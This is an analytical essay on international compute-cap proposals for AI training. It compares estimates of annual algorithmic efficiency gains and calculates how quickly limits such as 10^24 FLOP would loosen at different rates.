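A treaty could avoid repeated decisions by including a schedule, such as dividing the limit by three every year. Heim and Koessler describe a related threshold that moves automatically because it is tied to the largest existing model, or set at a tenth of its compute. This could work for an oversight limit but not for a ban, because nobody could legally train a larger model, so the threshold would stay still while algorithms improved. A ban that tightens automatically would have to follow the calendar or a measurement of *g*.

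The advantage of a schedule is that the limit falls unless officials act. Under all the table's procedures for lowering the limit, inaction leaves it unchanged or, in Dalrymple's case, lets it rise, so a lobbyist who wants a weaker cap only has to delay a decision. With a schedule, a company that wants more compute has to persuade governments to intervene. Developers would also know years in advance how large a run they could plan.

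A disadvantage of a fixed schedule is that its drafters have to guess *g*. Suppose they divide the limit by three every year. If *g* turned out to be 4, effective compute under the limit would still grow about fourfold in five years. If it were 2, the limit after five years would be nearly eight times lower than necessary and would forbid many harmless models. The error would be larger still if the institute's research restrictions brought *g* close to 1, because two years of cuts would then reduce the limit to a ninth for no benefit and make enforcement much harder. A fixed schedule also can't account for a sudden jump in efficiency like the one the Transformer brought.

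Officials could respond to all of these cases, provided they noticed and agreed in time. But they could also raise the limit. Heim and Koessler give respectable reasons for doing so:

- Regulators may learn that models above the threshold are safer than they feared.
- As training gets cheaper, more universities and small firms reach the threshold, which burdens them and the regulator.
- Society may learn to defend itself against a given ability, for example by using AI to repair software before criminals attack it.

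For these reasons, they regard algorithmic progress as setting only the maximum speed at which a threshold may have to fall.

The argument about burdens is weaker for a ban than for an inspection rule. If thousands of small groups can afford a run that might be dangerous, exempting them all defeats the purpose of the ban. The argument about defences depends on the type of danger. Scher and colleagues believe that some AI-assisted attacks, possibly with biological weapons, will remain much easier to carry out than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect attackers to be ahead for a time. They also doubt that any preparation could make society safe from a superintelligence. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to let the limit fall more slowly than *g*, though someone mainly concerned about fraud or hacking could reasonably accept a slower decline.

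Under the institute's agreement, the United States and China can each veto a rise in the limit as well as a cut. This protects the limit from a single government that wants to abandon it, but it also makes the starting figure hard to change. The institute proposes a low starting limit partly because negotiators can raise it later, but either country could block that.

A treaty could combine the two approaches, though none of the proposals in the table does. The limit would fall by a stated factor each year unless the Executive Council agreed to suspend the cut, and the Director-General would keep the power to make deeper emergency cuts. Either government could then veto a suspension, and the limit would fall as scheduled. Governments might hesitate to sign a treaty that became stricter every year without their consent, and they would have to agree on the factor before knowing how well the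 research restrictions worked.

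## Measured rates of algorithmic progress

Published estimates of *g*, the annual efficiency factor, range from below 2 to about 60. The studies hold different things fixed, cover different years and count different kinds of improvement, so several estimates could be correct even though they differ.

To estimate *g*, researchers measure how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. Training models of every size with each year's methods would be ideal but far too expensive, so most researchers study models that developers built for their own purposes. The newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

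*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) distinguishes two quantities that people call algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an ability that some model has already reached. Researchers can observe it from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the best ability anyone can reach, apart from the effect of using more compute. To measure it, researchers might ask how much compute a developer with 2012 methods would have needed to match a 2018 model. Nobody trained such a model with 2012 methods, so they have to extrapolate from a scaling law.

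### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured catch-up progress by training public versions of later networks and counting the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. In their test, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the pictures, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, so *g* was about 1.7.

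The result depends on some small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and *g* about 1.6. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how quickly a network adjusts its parameters, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold.

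Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress, mainly because it starts counting only after a model has reached the chosen accuracy, which leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. Their few data points outside image recognition suggest faster rates. For machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, a *g* of about 3.9. That figure comes from comparing only two systems, one of which was the first Transformer.

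Two years later, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy chosen, counting only a model's single best guess. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months (*g* = 2.9), and the compute needed to reach 84% halved every 5.4 months (*g* = 4.7). At 88%, which only the best recent models could reach, it halved every 20 days, a *g* of about 250,000. A very demanding threshold makes older methods look extremely inefficient, because they might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

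Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the published results of many ImageNet models, which avoided the need to choose a threshold. The formula treats accuracy as rising with effective compute and effective data, each of which depends on the amount a developer used and the year of publication. They estimated *g* by comparing the effect of a later year with the effect of more compute. They found that effective compute doubled every 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. In annual terms, *g* was 2.5, with a range of 1.4 to 10. Aguirre cites the same rate.

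The interval is wide because the data are few and noisy, and quite different versions of the formula fit them about equally well. The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, which the data are too limited to test.

### Language models at a fixed test loss

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They held fixed a model's test loss, which is its error when predicting the next word fragment in text it has not seen. Their main dataset covered 2012 to 2023 and came from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. It had the necessary details for 231 models, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

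They started from a standard scaling law. With *N* parameters and *D* word fragments of training data, the loss is roughly

loss = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

where *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with effective amounts that grow by a constant factor each year. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so multiplying the two yearly factors gives *g*.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tests about 90 versions of its formula on models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor (*g*) of 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Combining the ten best versions gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The short end of that interval implies a *g* of 256,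 so the choice of formula adds much uncertainty that the usual "about 3" leaves out.

The rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain half that large between actual models in their data. Compute grew as methods improved, so the formula may attribute the effect of one to the other. According to Gundlach and others, discussed below, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

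The 2024 study also could not separate better algorithms from better data. It covered only pre-training, so it missed any gains from post-training.

### Whether small runs get the same gains

Using a single *g* means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training models themselves.

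Gundlach and colleagues first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The Transformer with all its improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. After adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain a gain of about 76-fold. Spread over 2012 to 2023, that is a *g* of only 1.5.

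Their second experiment compared LSTMs and Transformers over a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gave a factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues combined this with a 3.7-fold gain from a 2022 discovery about how to divide compute between parameters and data, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, for a total of 3,360-fold, or a *g* of about 2.1.

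Two changes, the move from LSTMs to the Transformer and the 2022 discovery, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both save more in larger runs. The other improvements saved about the same proportion at every size that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the fitted trends start at 10^16 FLOP, about a million times less compute than the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results. They did no experiments on data quality and left out methods developed after 2023.

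Their results also show that *g* depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Mixture-of-experts Transformers are a modern type of model that uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever-larger models of this type appears to become about 63% more efficient every year. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no yearly progress.

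These findings offer limited reassurance about a cap, because the slow rate of 1.5 applies to very small runs. The proposed bans begin at 10^24 FLOP or more, well above even the 2023 budget in the extrapolation.

### Combined benchmark scores

Test loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users, so recent studies use benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Individual benchmarks are hard to use over long periods because new models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) works around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its formula predicts a score of 50% when a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, rising towards 100% for more able models and falling towards 0% for less able ones. Fitted to 1,324 scores, the formula gives GPT-4 an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5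 an ability of 2.65.

They then assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. To find *k*, they needed models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. Only three families qualified, all made by Meta, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models at any time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so

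*g* = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to *k*. The first Llama family gives a *g* of 5 and the second gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 differs so much. They trust its result less but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, *g* ranges from 1 to 50.

The most capable models are not always the most efficient, because a company can make up for poor methods with more chips. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the highest *b*, they got a *g* of about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Both estimates assume that *k* stays constant over time, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Ho and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the problem but did not have enough data to test the assumption.

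### Catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025

MIRI measured catch-up progress more directly. Its post, published in December 2025, combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, MIRI listed the models that reached the score with less compute than any model before them. It then drew a line through those record-setting models, and the slope of the line gives *g* for that score. The full post on LessWrong gives the results for each score:

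| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Period | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17 |
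| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000 |

MIRI also calculated slopes for scores of 50 to 60, but gave them no weight in its average because they cover less than two months. The average of the others, weighted by how much MIRI trusted each one, is 57, which the title rounds to 60. The median of all the slopes is 16.

The weighted average of 57 depends heavily on two rows. Without the row with a score of 45, it falls to about 25. Without the row with a score of 25 as well, it falls to about 17, almost the same as the median.

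The row for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and probably used far less. Grok 3 was an inefficient starting point. As MIRI points out, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

A commenter on the post argued that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. MIRI repeated the analysis without either model and got a weighted average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong, but still thought the method unreliable because its results vary so much.

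As a separate check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and scored higher on the index. That 11-fold reduction in training compute is equivalent to a *g* of about 47. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering and used about seven times as many word fragments to complete the index's tests, so running it offset some of the compute saved in training.

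After considering other studies, MIRI settled on a *g* of about 20 for the year ahead, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. MIRI predicted that somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23, which implies a *g* of about 13. The date has passed, but a fair check would need scores on the 2025 version of the index, and MIRI expected Artificial Analysis to change the index's benchmarks.

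Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method in an appendix to their 2025 paper. They got values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and called the method "quite unreliable". MIRI replies that Ho and colleagues' preferred method depends on only twelve Llama models, fewer than the appendix method uses. Both criticisms are fair, and neither side has enough data to resolve the disagreement.

### The estimates as annual factors

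The table gives every result as a yearly rate. Intervals are 95% confidence intervals except where marked.

| Study | What it holds fixed | Years covered | *g* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation quality of a 2014 system | 2014–2017 | 3.9 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy, by formula | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
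| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Test loss, by formula | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, very small runs | Test loss, mainly by experiment | 2012–2023 | 1.5 | None given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | Test loss, by extrapolation | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Combined benchmark ability | To 2025 | 6 | 1–50 (range of estimates) |
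| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most efficient models | Combined benchmark ability | To 2025 | 9 | 3–40 (range of estimates) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct method | Combined benchmark ability | To 2025 | 10 | 2–400 (range of estimates) |
| MIRI, median | Artificial Analysis index score | 2023–2025 | 16 | None given |
| MIRI, weighted average | Artificial Analysis index score | 2023–2025 | 57 | None given |
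| MIRI, overall forecast | Artificial Analysis index score | 2025–2026 | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |

Other writers favor the lower end of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold a year, possibly by ten times or more. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

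### Why the estimates differ

The older language-model estimates hold test loss fixed, which mainly reflects pre-training. The other group holds a benchmark score fixed, which also rises when a developer teaches a finished model to follow instructions, use tools or reason in steps. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that reasoning training improves a model as much as roughly ten times the pre-training compute would. If developers made that gain over two years, it would multiply *g* by about 3.2 during that time, for example from 2.7 to about 8.5. That could explain most of the gap between Ho and colleagues' 2024 and 2025 estimates, although reasoning models also cost more to run.

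Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. Once a company has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth attempting and may learn how it was done. They can also train a small model on a larger model's output.

MIRI counts the gains from distillation, while the main analysis of Ho and colleagues excludes models they believe were distilled. MIRI objects that developers often don't disclose using distillation, so nobody can exclude every distilled model. The choice may not matter much, since Ho and colleagues got similar results in an appendix that included the suspected distilled models.

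Better data affects all the estimates, and none of them cleanly separates its effect from that of better algorithms. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets in which a new dataset made training ten times as efficient, though most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other.

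Some apparent benchmark progress may not be real. Developers sometimes train specifically for well-known tests, and over time the questions and answers leak into the training data. Both make a newer model look more capable than it is, which raises *g*. The Artificial Analysis index also gives considerable weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools, and few developers trained for those in 2023. MIRI accepts these objections but argues that it makes sense to test models on what people now use them for. Because of these problems, the commenter expected real ability to improve more slowly than index scores.

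Missing data could bias the catch-up figures in either direction. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model to reach Grok 3's level, but the analysis excludes it for lack of a good compute estimate. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, including it would make the drop at that score smaller. The commenter usually expects missing models to make *g* look too low, since the most efficient ones may be among them. Errors in the compute estimates probably push *g* up, because the method selects the model with the lowest estimated compute. MIRI found that an early version of its own result, about 200, rested on a couple of wrong entries in Epoch AI's database.

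### Falling prices

The price of using an AI model has fallen faster than most estimates of *g*. Companies charge per token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. MIRI calculated that the price per token for a given index score fell about 82-fold a year on a weighted average. OpenAI has given a figure of 40-fold a year, and Epoch AI found rates of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year for three levels of ability.

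These figures ignore how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use many more. In another 2025 paper, "The Price of Progress", Gundlach and colleagues accounted for token use and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, which many firms can offer, to remove the effect of competition on prices. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year.

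Training costs need the same correction. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The compute needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold over four years. The rest of the drop in cost came from better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware.

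A compute cap limits the number of operations, so cheaper chips and price wars do not let anyone train a better model under it. The prices are also for running models, while *g* is about training them. MIRI treats the price data as weak evidence that its estimate of 20 to 60 for training is too high.

### The rate that matters for a cap

To stop anyone from passing a given level of ability, a regulator needs to know the least compute any developer would need to reach it each year. If a model with that ability already exists, the regulator should measure catch-up progress. The estimate should follow the most efficient developers, because one of them is enough to defeat the cap. It should also include gains from post-training and better data, which developers can use without exceeding a limit on the main training run.

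Whether the estimate should include distillation depends on how a treaty counts compute. It should under MIRI's agreement, which doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, but mostly shouldn't under Aguirre's rules, which count it. Similarly, having a model reason at length gets around a limit on training, but not Aguirre's separate limit on how fast anyone may run a model.

If no model has the ability yet, frontier progress is the better guide, because developers have no model to copy from. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would involve both rates. Developers could first catch up with the larger models trained before the ban, and would then have to make further progress without a more capable model to learn from.

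Either rate might change under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because the largest past gains came from methods that work best in very large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests that researchers may have found such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a cap, they might look for methods that work best just below the limit. Compute grew throughout the period these studies cover, so the historical record can't show which explanation is right.

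The Qwen comparison gives some reason to expect progress under a cap. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, so methods that help runs of that size were improving quickly in 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depended on larger models.

Secrecy could also slow catch-up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their best methods and data to themselves, although smaller developers would still catch up in the long run if some progress were shared. This secrecy would do little to keep a cap effective, because the leading companies could use their secret methods in training runs under the limit. Public models may therefore understate what the best-equipped developer could achieve with a permitted run.

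For abilities that models already have, the most plausible *g* in the recent data is about 10 to 20. The median from Ho and colleagues' direct method is 10, the commenter's forecast implies 13, and MIRI's overall estimate is 20. These figures rely on similar benchmarks and largely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, so they are not independent, and training for the tests probably inflates all of them. Even so, MIRI and its critic agree that 3, the rate behind MIRI's proposed limits, is too low for catch-up progress. For abilities beyond today's models, Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates of 6 to 9 are the closest available, and a rate near 3 is still possible.

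## How long each starting limit would hold at the measured rates

The estimates of *g* differ so much that a single expiry date for a compute cap would be misleading, so it makes sense to test the proposals at four rates:

- ***g* = 3** is the rate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cited when it explained its limits.
- ***g* = 6** is the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues for the most capable models.
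- ***g* = 16** is the median in MIRI's study of catch-up progress.
- ***g* = 60** is the weighted average in the same study, rounded up. It depends heavily on a few unusual models, so it serves here as a pessimistic case.

Of the four, 16 is probably the closest for abilities that some model already has, but 6 is a better guess for abilities beyond today's models.

Nearly all the times below come from one formula. Under a fixed limit, effective compute grows by a factor of *g*^*t* in *t* years. The time until it has grown by a factor *F* is therefore

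*t* = log *F* / log *g*

For a tenfold rise at *g* = 3, this is 1 / 0.477, or 2.1 years.

### The same figure at different dates

Miotti proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP in November 2023, and Scher and colleagues proposed one at the same figure in November 2025. Algorithms improved during those two years, so the newer limit permits *g*^2 times as much effective compute, which is 9 times as much at *g* = 3, 36 times at *g* = 6, 256 times at *g* = 16 and 3,600 times at *g* = 60.

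For each of the older bans, the table divides the limit by *g*^*t*, where *t* is the time from the proposal to November 2025. The result is the compute a developer needed in November 2025 to get what the limit allowed when it was proposed. Bilge's treaty has no exact date, so the table uses an assumed date of November 2023.

| Proposal | Stated limit (FLOP) | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
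|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge, 2023 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| Miotti, November 2023 | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

PauseAI's limit is ten times MIRI's, but PauseAI proposed it 13 months earlier. If *g* was above about 8, PauseAI's limit was the stricter of the two after adjusting for algorithmic progress. Aguirre's 2025 limit of 10^27 FLOP stays far above the others at every rate.

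None of these texts adjusts its own figure for algorithmic progress, so if governments adopted Miotti's treaty now, its limit would be about as loose as MIRI's and looser than Miotti intended in 2023. The largest models also use more training compute than they did then. Miotti's limit was a 21st of GPT-4's training compute, while MIRI's was a 500th of Grok 4's. MIRI's limit was therefore further below the largest models of its day, even though it permits more capable models than Miotti's did in 2023.

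### The life of a fixed limit

A limit doesn't stop holding at any single moment, so the table uses two markers. The first is the time until effective compute at the limit rises tenfold, and the second is the time until a run at the limit matches a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods, about the size of Grok 4's. To reach the second marker, MIRI's limit needs a 5 × 10^26 / 10^24 = 500-fold rise, which takes log 500 / log 3 = 5.7 years if effective compute triples each year.

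| Years until | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute under any fixed limit rises tenfold | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A 10^24 run (MIRI, Miotti) matches the 2025 run | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| A 10^25 run (PauseAI) matches it | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| A 2.5 × 10^25 run (Bilge) matches it | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Aguirre's limit has no row for the 2025 run because it already permits one twice as large.

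The second marker matters for MIRI's agreement because people could keep using models that predate the agreement. Until a 10^24 run can match the best of those models, new models would mostly be worse. After that, each year's permitted runs would produce the best models yet. Counting from mid-2025, a 10^24 run would catch up in early 2031 at *g* = 3, but in autumn 2027 at *g* = 16.

Using a single rate is a simplification, because developers catch up faster than they advance the frontier. If they caught up at *g* = 16 and then advanced at *g* = 6, a 10^24 run would match Grok 4's after 2.2 years and a run ten times the size of Grok 4's after another 1.3 years, for a total of 3.5 years.

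Grok 4 may be too easy a baseline to beat, because xAI seems to have used a lot of compute for the performance it achieved. When MIRI includes models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 is the first model to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed that score in late September with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 130 times less. The gap reflects DeepSeek's much more efficient methods, at least for the tasks in this index, rather than a 130-fold improvement in algorithms in under three months.

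DeepSeek's model used only about four times as much compute as a 10^24 FLOP run. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in about 15 months at *g* = 3 and 6 months at *g* = 16. The critic who commented on MIRI's study gave an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP for the least compute needed to train a model that would score 65 by the end of September 2026. So even the critic thought it about 90% likely that somebody could reach Grok 4's level on this index without exceeding MIRI's limit. Index scores exaggerate real ability when developers train for the tests, so a permitted model might still have been worse than Grok 4 at other work. But for a regulator worried about existing abilities, the estimate of 5.7 years at *g* = 3 looks much too long.

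### Delays before and between reviews

Any limit loosens while officials wait to review it. The table shows how much effective compute grows during a delay.

| Delay | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
| One year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
| Two years | 9-fold | 36-fold | 256-fold | 3,600-fold |

Miotti's yearly conference would be tolerable at *g* = 3. At *g* = 16, effective compute would grow 16-fold between meetings, twice the roughly eightfold increase in training compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. With reviews every two months, effective compute would at most double between reviews at any of the four rates.

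PauseAI left its figure unchanged for 19 months. In that time, the effective compute of a run at the limit increased by a factor of about 17 at *g* = 6 and about 80 at *g* = 16.

The wait before a treaty takes effect may matter more than the gaps between reviews. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after the proposal, and warned that 10^24 FLOP models would by then be more capable, "maybe much more capable". How much more capable depends almost entirely on *g*. At *g* = 3, the limit would initially allow models as capable as those trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in November 2025, which is still modest. At *g* = 20, MIRI's own forecast for catch-up progress, the range is 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the upper end is close to the compute used to train Grok 4.

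MIRI published that forecast in December 2025, a month after the agreement, and repeated the 10^24 figure unchanged in May 2026. It may still consider 10^24 safe, since it aims to prevent superintelligence. But most of the 500-fold margin between its limit and the largest runs of 2025 could be gone before the agreement takes effect.

Negotiators could correct for the wait by dividing the limit by *g*^*t*. To make a limit that takes effect after 18 months as strict as 10^24 was in November 2025, they would set it at 1.9 × 10^23 if *g* = 3, 6.8 × 10^22 if *g* = 6, or 1.6 × 10^22 if *g* = 16. The last figure is barely above the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

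### The cuts that would keep effective compute constant

To cancel algorithmic progress, a regulator has to divide the limit by *g* every year, or by the twelfth root of *g* every month. At *g* = 3, the twelfth root is 1.096, so the limit has to fall by 8.7% each month.

| | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut each year | 67% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Cut each month | 8.7% | 14% | 21% | 29% |
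| Years for a limit to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Years to fall from 10^25 to 10^22 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Years to fall from 10^27 to 10^22 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Monthly cuts are better than yearly ones with the same total effect. At *g* = 16, effective compute can rise 16-fold between yearly cuts but only about 1.3-fold between monthly ones. Developers would also find it easier to plan for a steady decline than for a 94% drop once a year.

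Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors do not monitor training below 10^22 FLOP. Once the prohibition limit fell to that level, every permitted run would be unmonitored, and the ban would apply to runs that need only slightly larger equipment than the permitted ones. Governments would have to lower the monitoring level in step with the prohibition limit from the first day.

MIRI's proposal gambles that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP and methods developed illegally. If secret research kept the old pace, an unmonitored run would match today's 10^24 FLOP run after 4.2 years at *g* = 3 and after 20 months at *g* = 16.

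### Aguirre's limit and MIRI's in years of progress

Aguirre's prohibition limit is a thousand times MIRI's. Algorithmic progress would make up that difference in 6.3 years at *g* = 3, 3.9 years at *g* = 6, 2.5 years at *g* = 16 and 1.7 years at *g* = 60. If governments adopted MIRI's limit and never changed it, the largest permitted run would by then have as much effective compute as the largest run Aguirre's limit allows at the start.

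The difference is easier to judge as a delay before a dangerous model appears. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model would take 10^29 FLOP to train with 2025 methods, or 200 times Grok 4's training compute. Without a cap, the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 5*g* a year. Under a fixed cap, it eventually grows only by a factor of *g* a year.

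| Years until the dangerous model becomes possible | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Fixed cap of 10^27 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fixed cap of 10^24 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

At *g* = 3, Aguirre's cap delays the model by about two years and MIRI's by more than eight. At *g* = 16, Aguirre's delays it by about five months and MIRI's by almost three years. If the model were dangerous at 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's cap would not delay it at all.

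The comparison leaves out the rest of Aguirre's plan, including the limit on inference speed and the liability rules. His plan also allows governments to lower the cap. If they lowered it by 83% a year to keep pace with *g* = 6, it would reach MIRI's starting limit in just under four years.

### What the arithmetic assumes

All these times assume that *g* stays constant, that small runs benefit as much as large ones, and that the cap does not affect research. Researchers have questioned each assumption, and some of the errors make the times too long while others make them too short.

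These times assume that *g* stays constant, but it could rise if AI systems take over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which better software produces better AI researchers, who then improve the software even faster. If that loop can run without more chips, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite hardware limits. Even with a milder acceleration, in which *g* started at 3 and doubled every year, a 10^24 run would match Grok 4's after about 3.3 years instead of 5.7.

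These estimates assume that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important improvements favour large runs, progress under a cap may be slower. At their *g* of 2.1, a 10^24 run would take 8.4 years to match Grok 4's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms add ability only as long as a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. In that model, progress under a fixed cap would eventually stop, even if AI systems were doing the research.

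The evidence conflicts on whether algorithmic progress favours large runs. Ho and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model algorithms had improved by making extra parameters and data more valuable, which would favour large runs, and found a negligible effect. Their formula predicted results about as badly when it allowed only this kind of progress as when it allowed no progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, but they extrapolated from very small runs. MIRI's comparison of two Qwen models also points to fast progress in runs below 10^24 FLOP.

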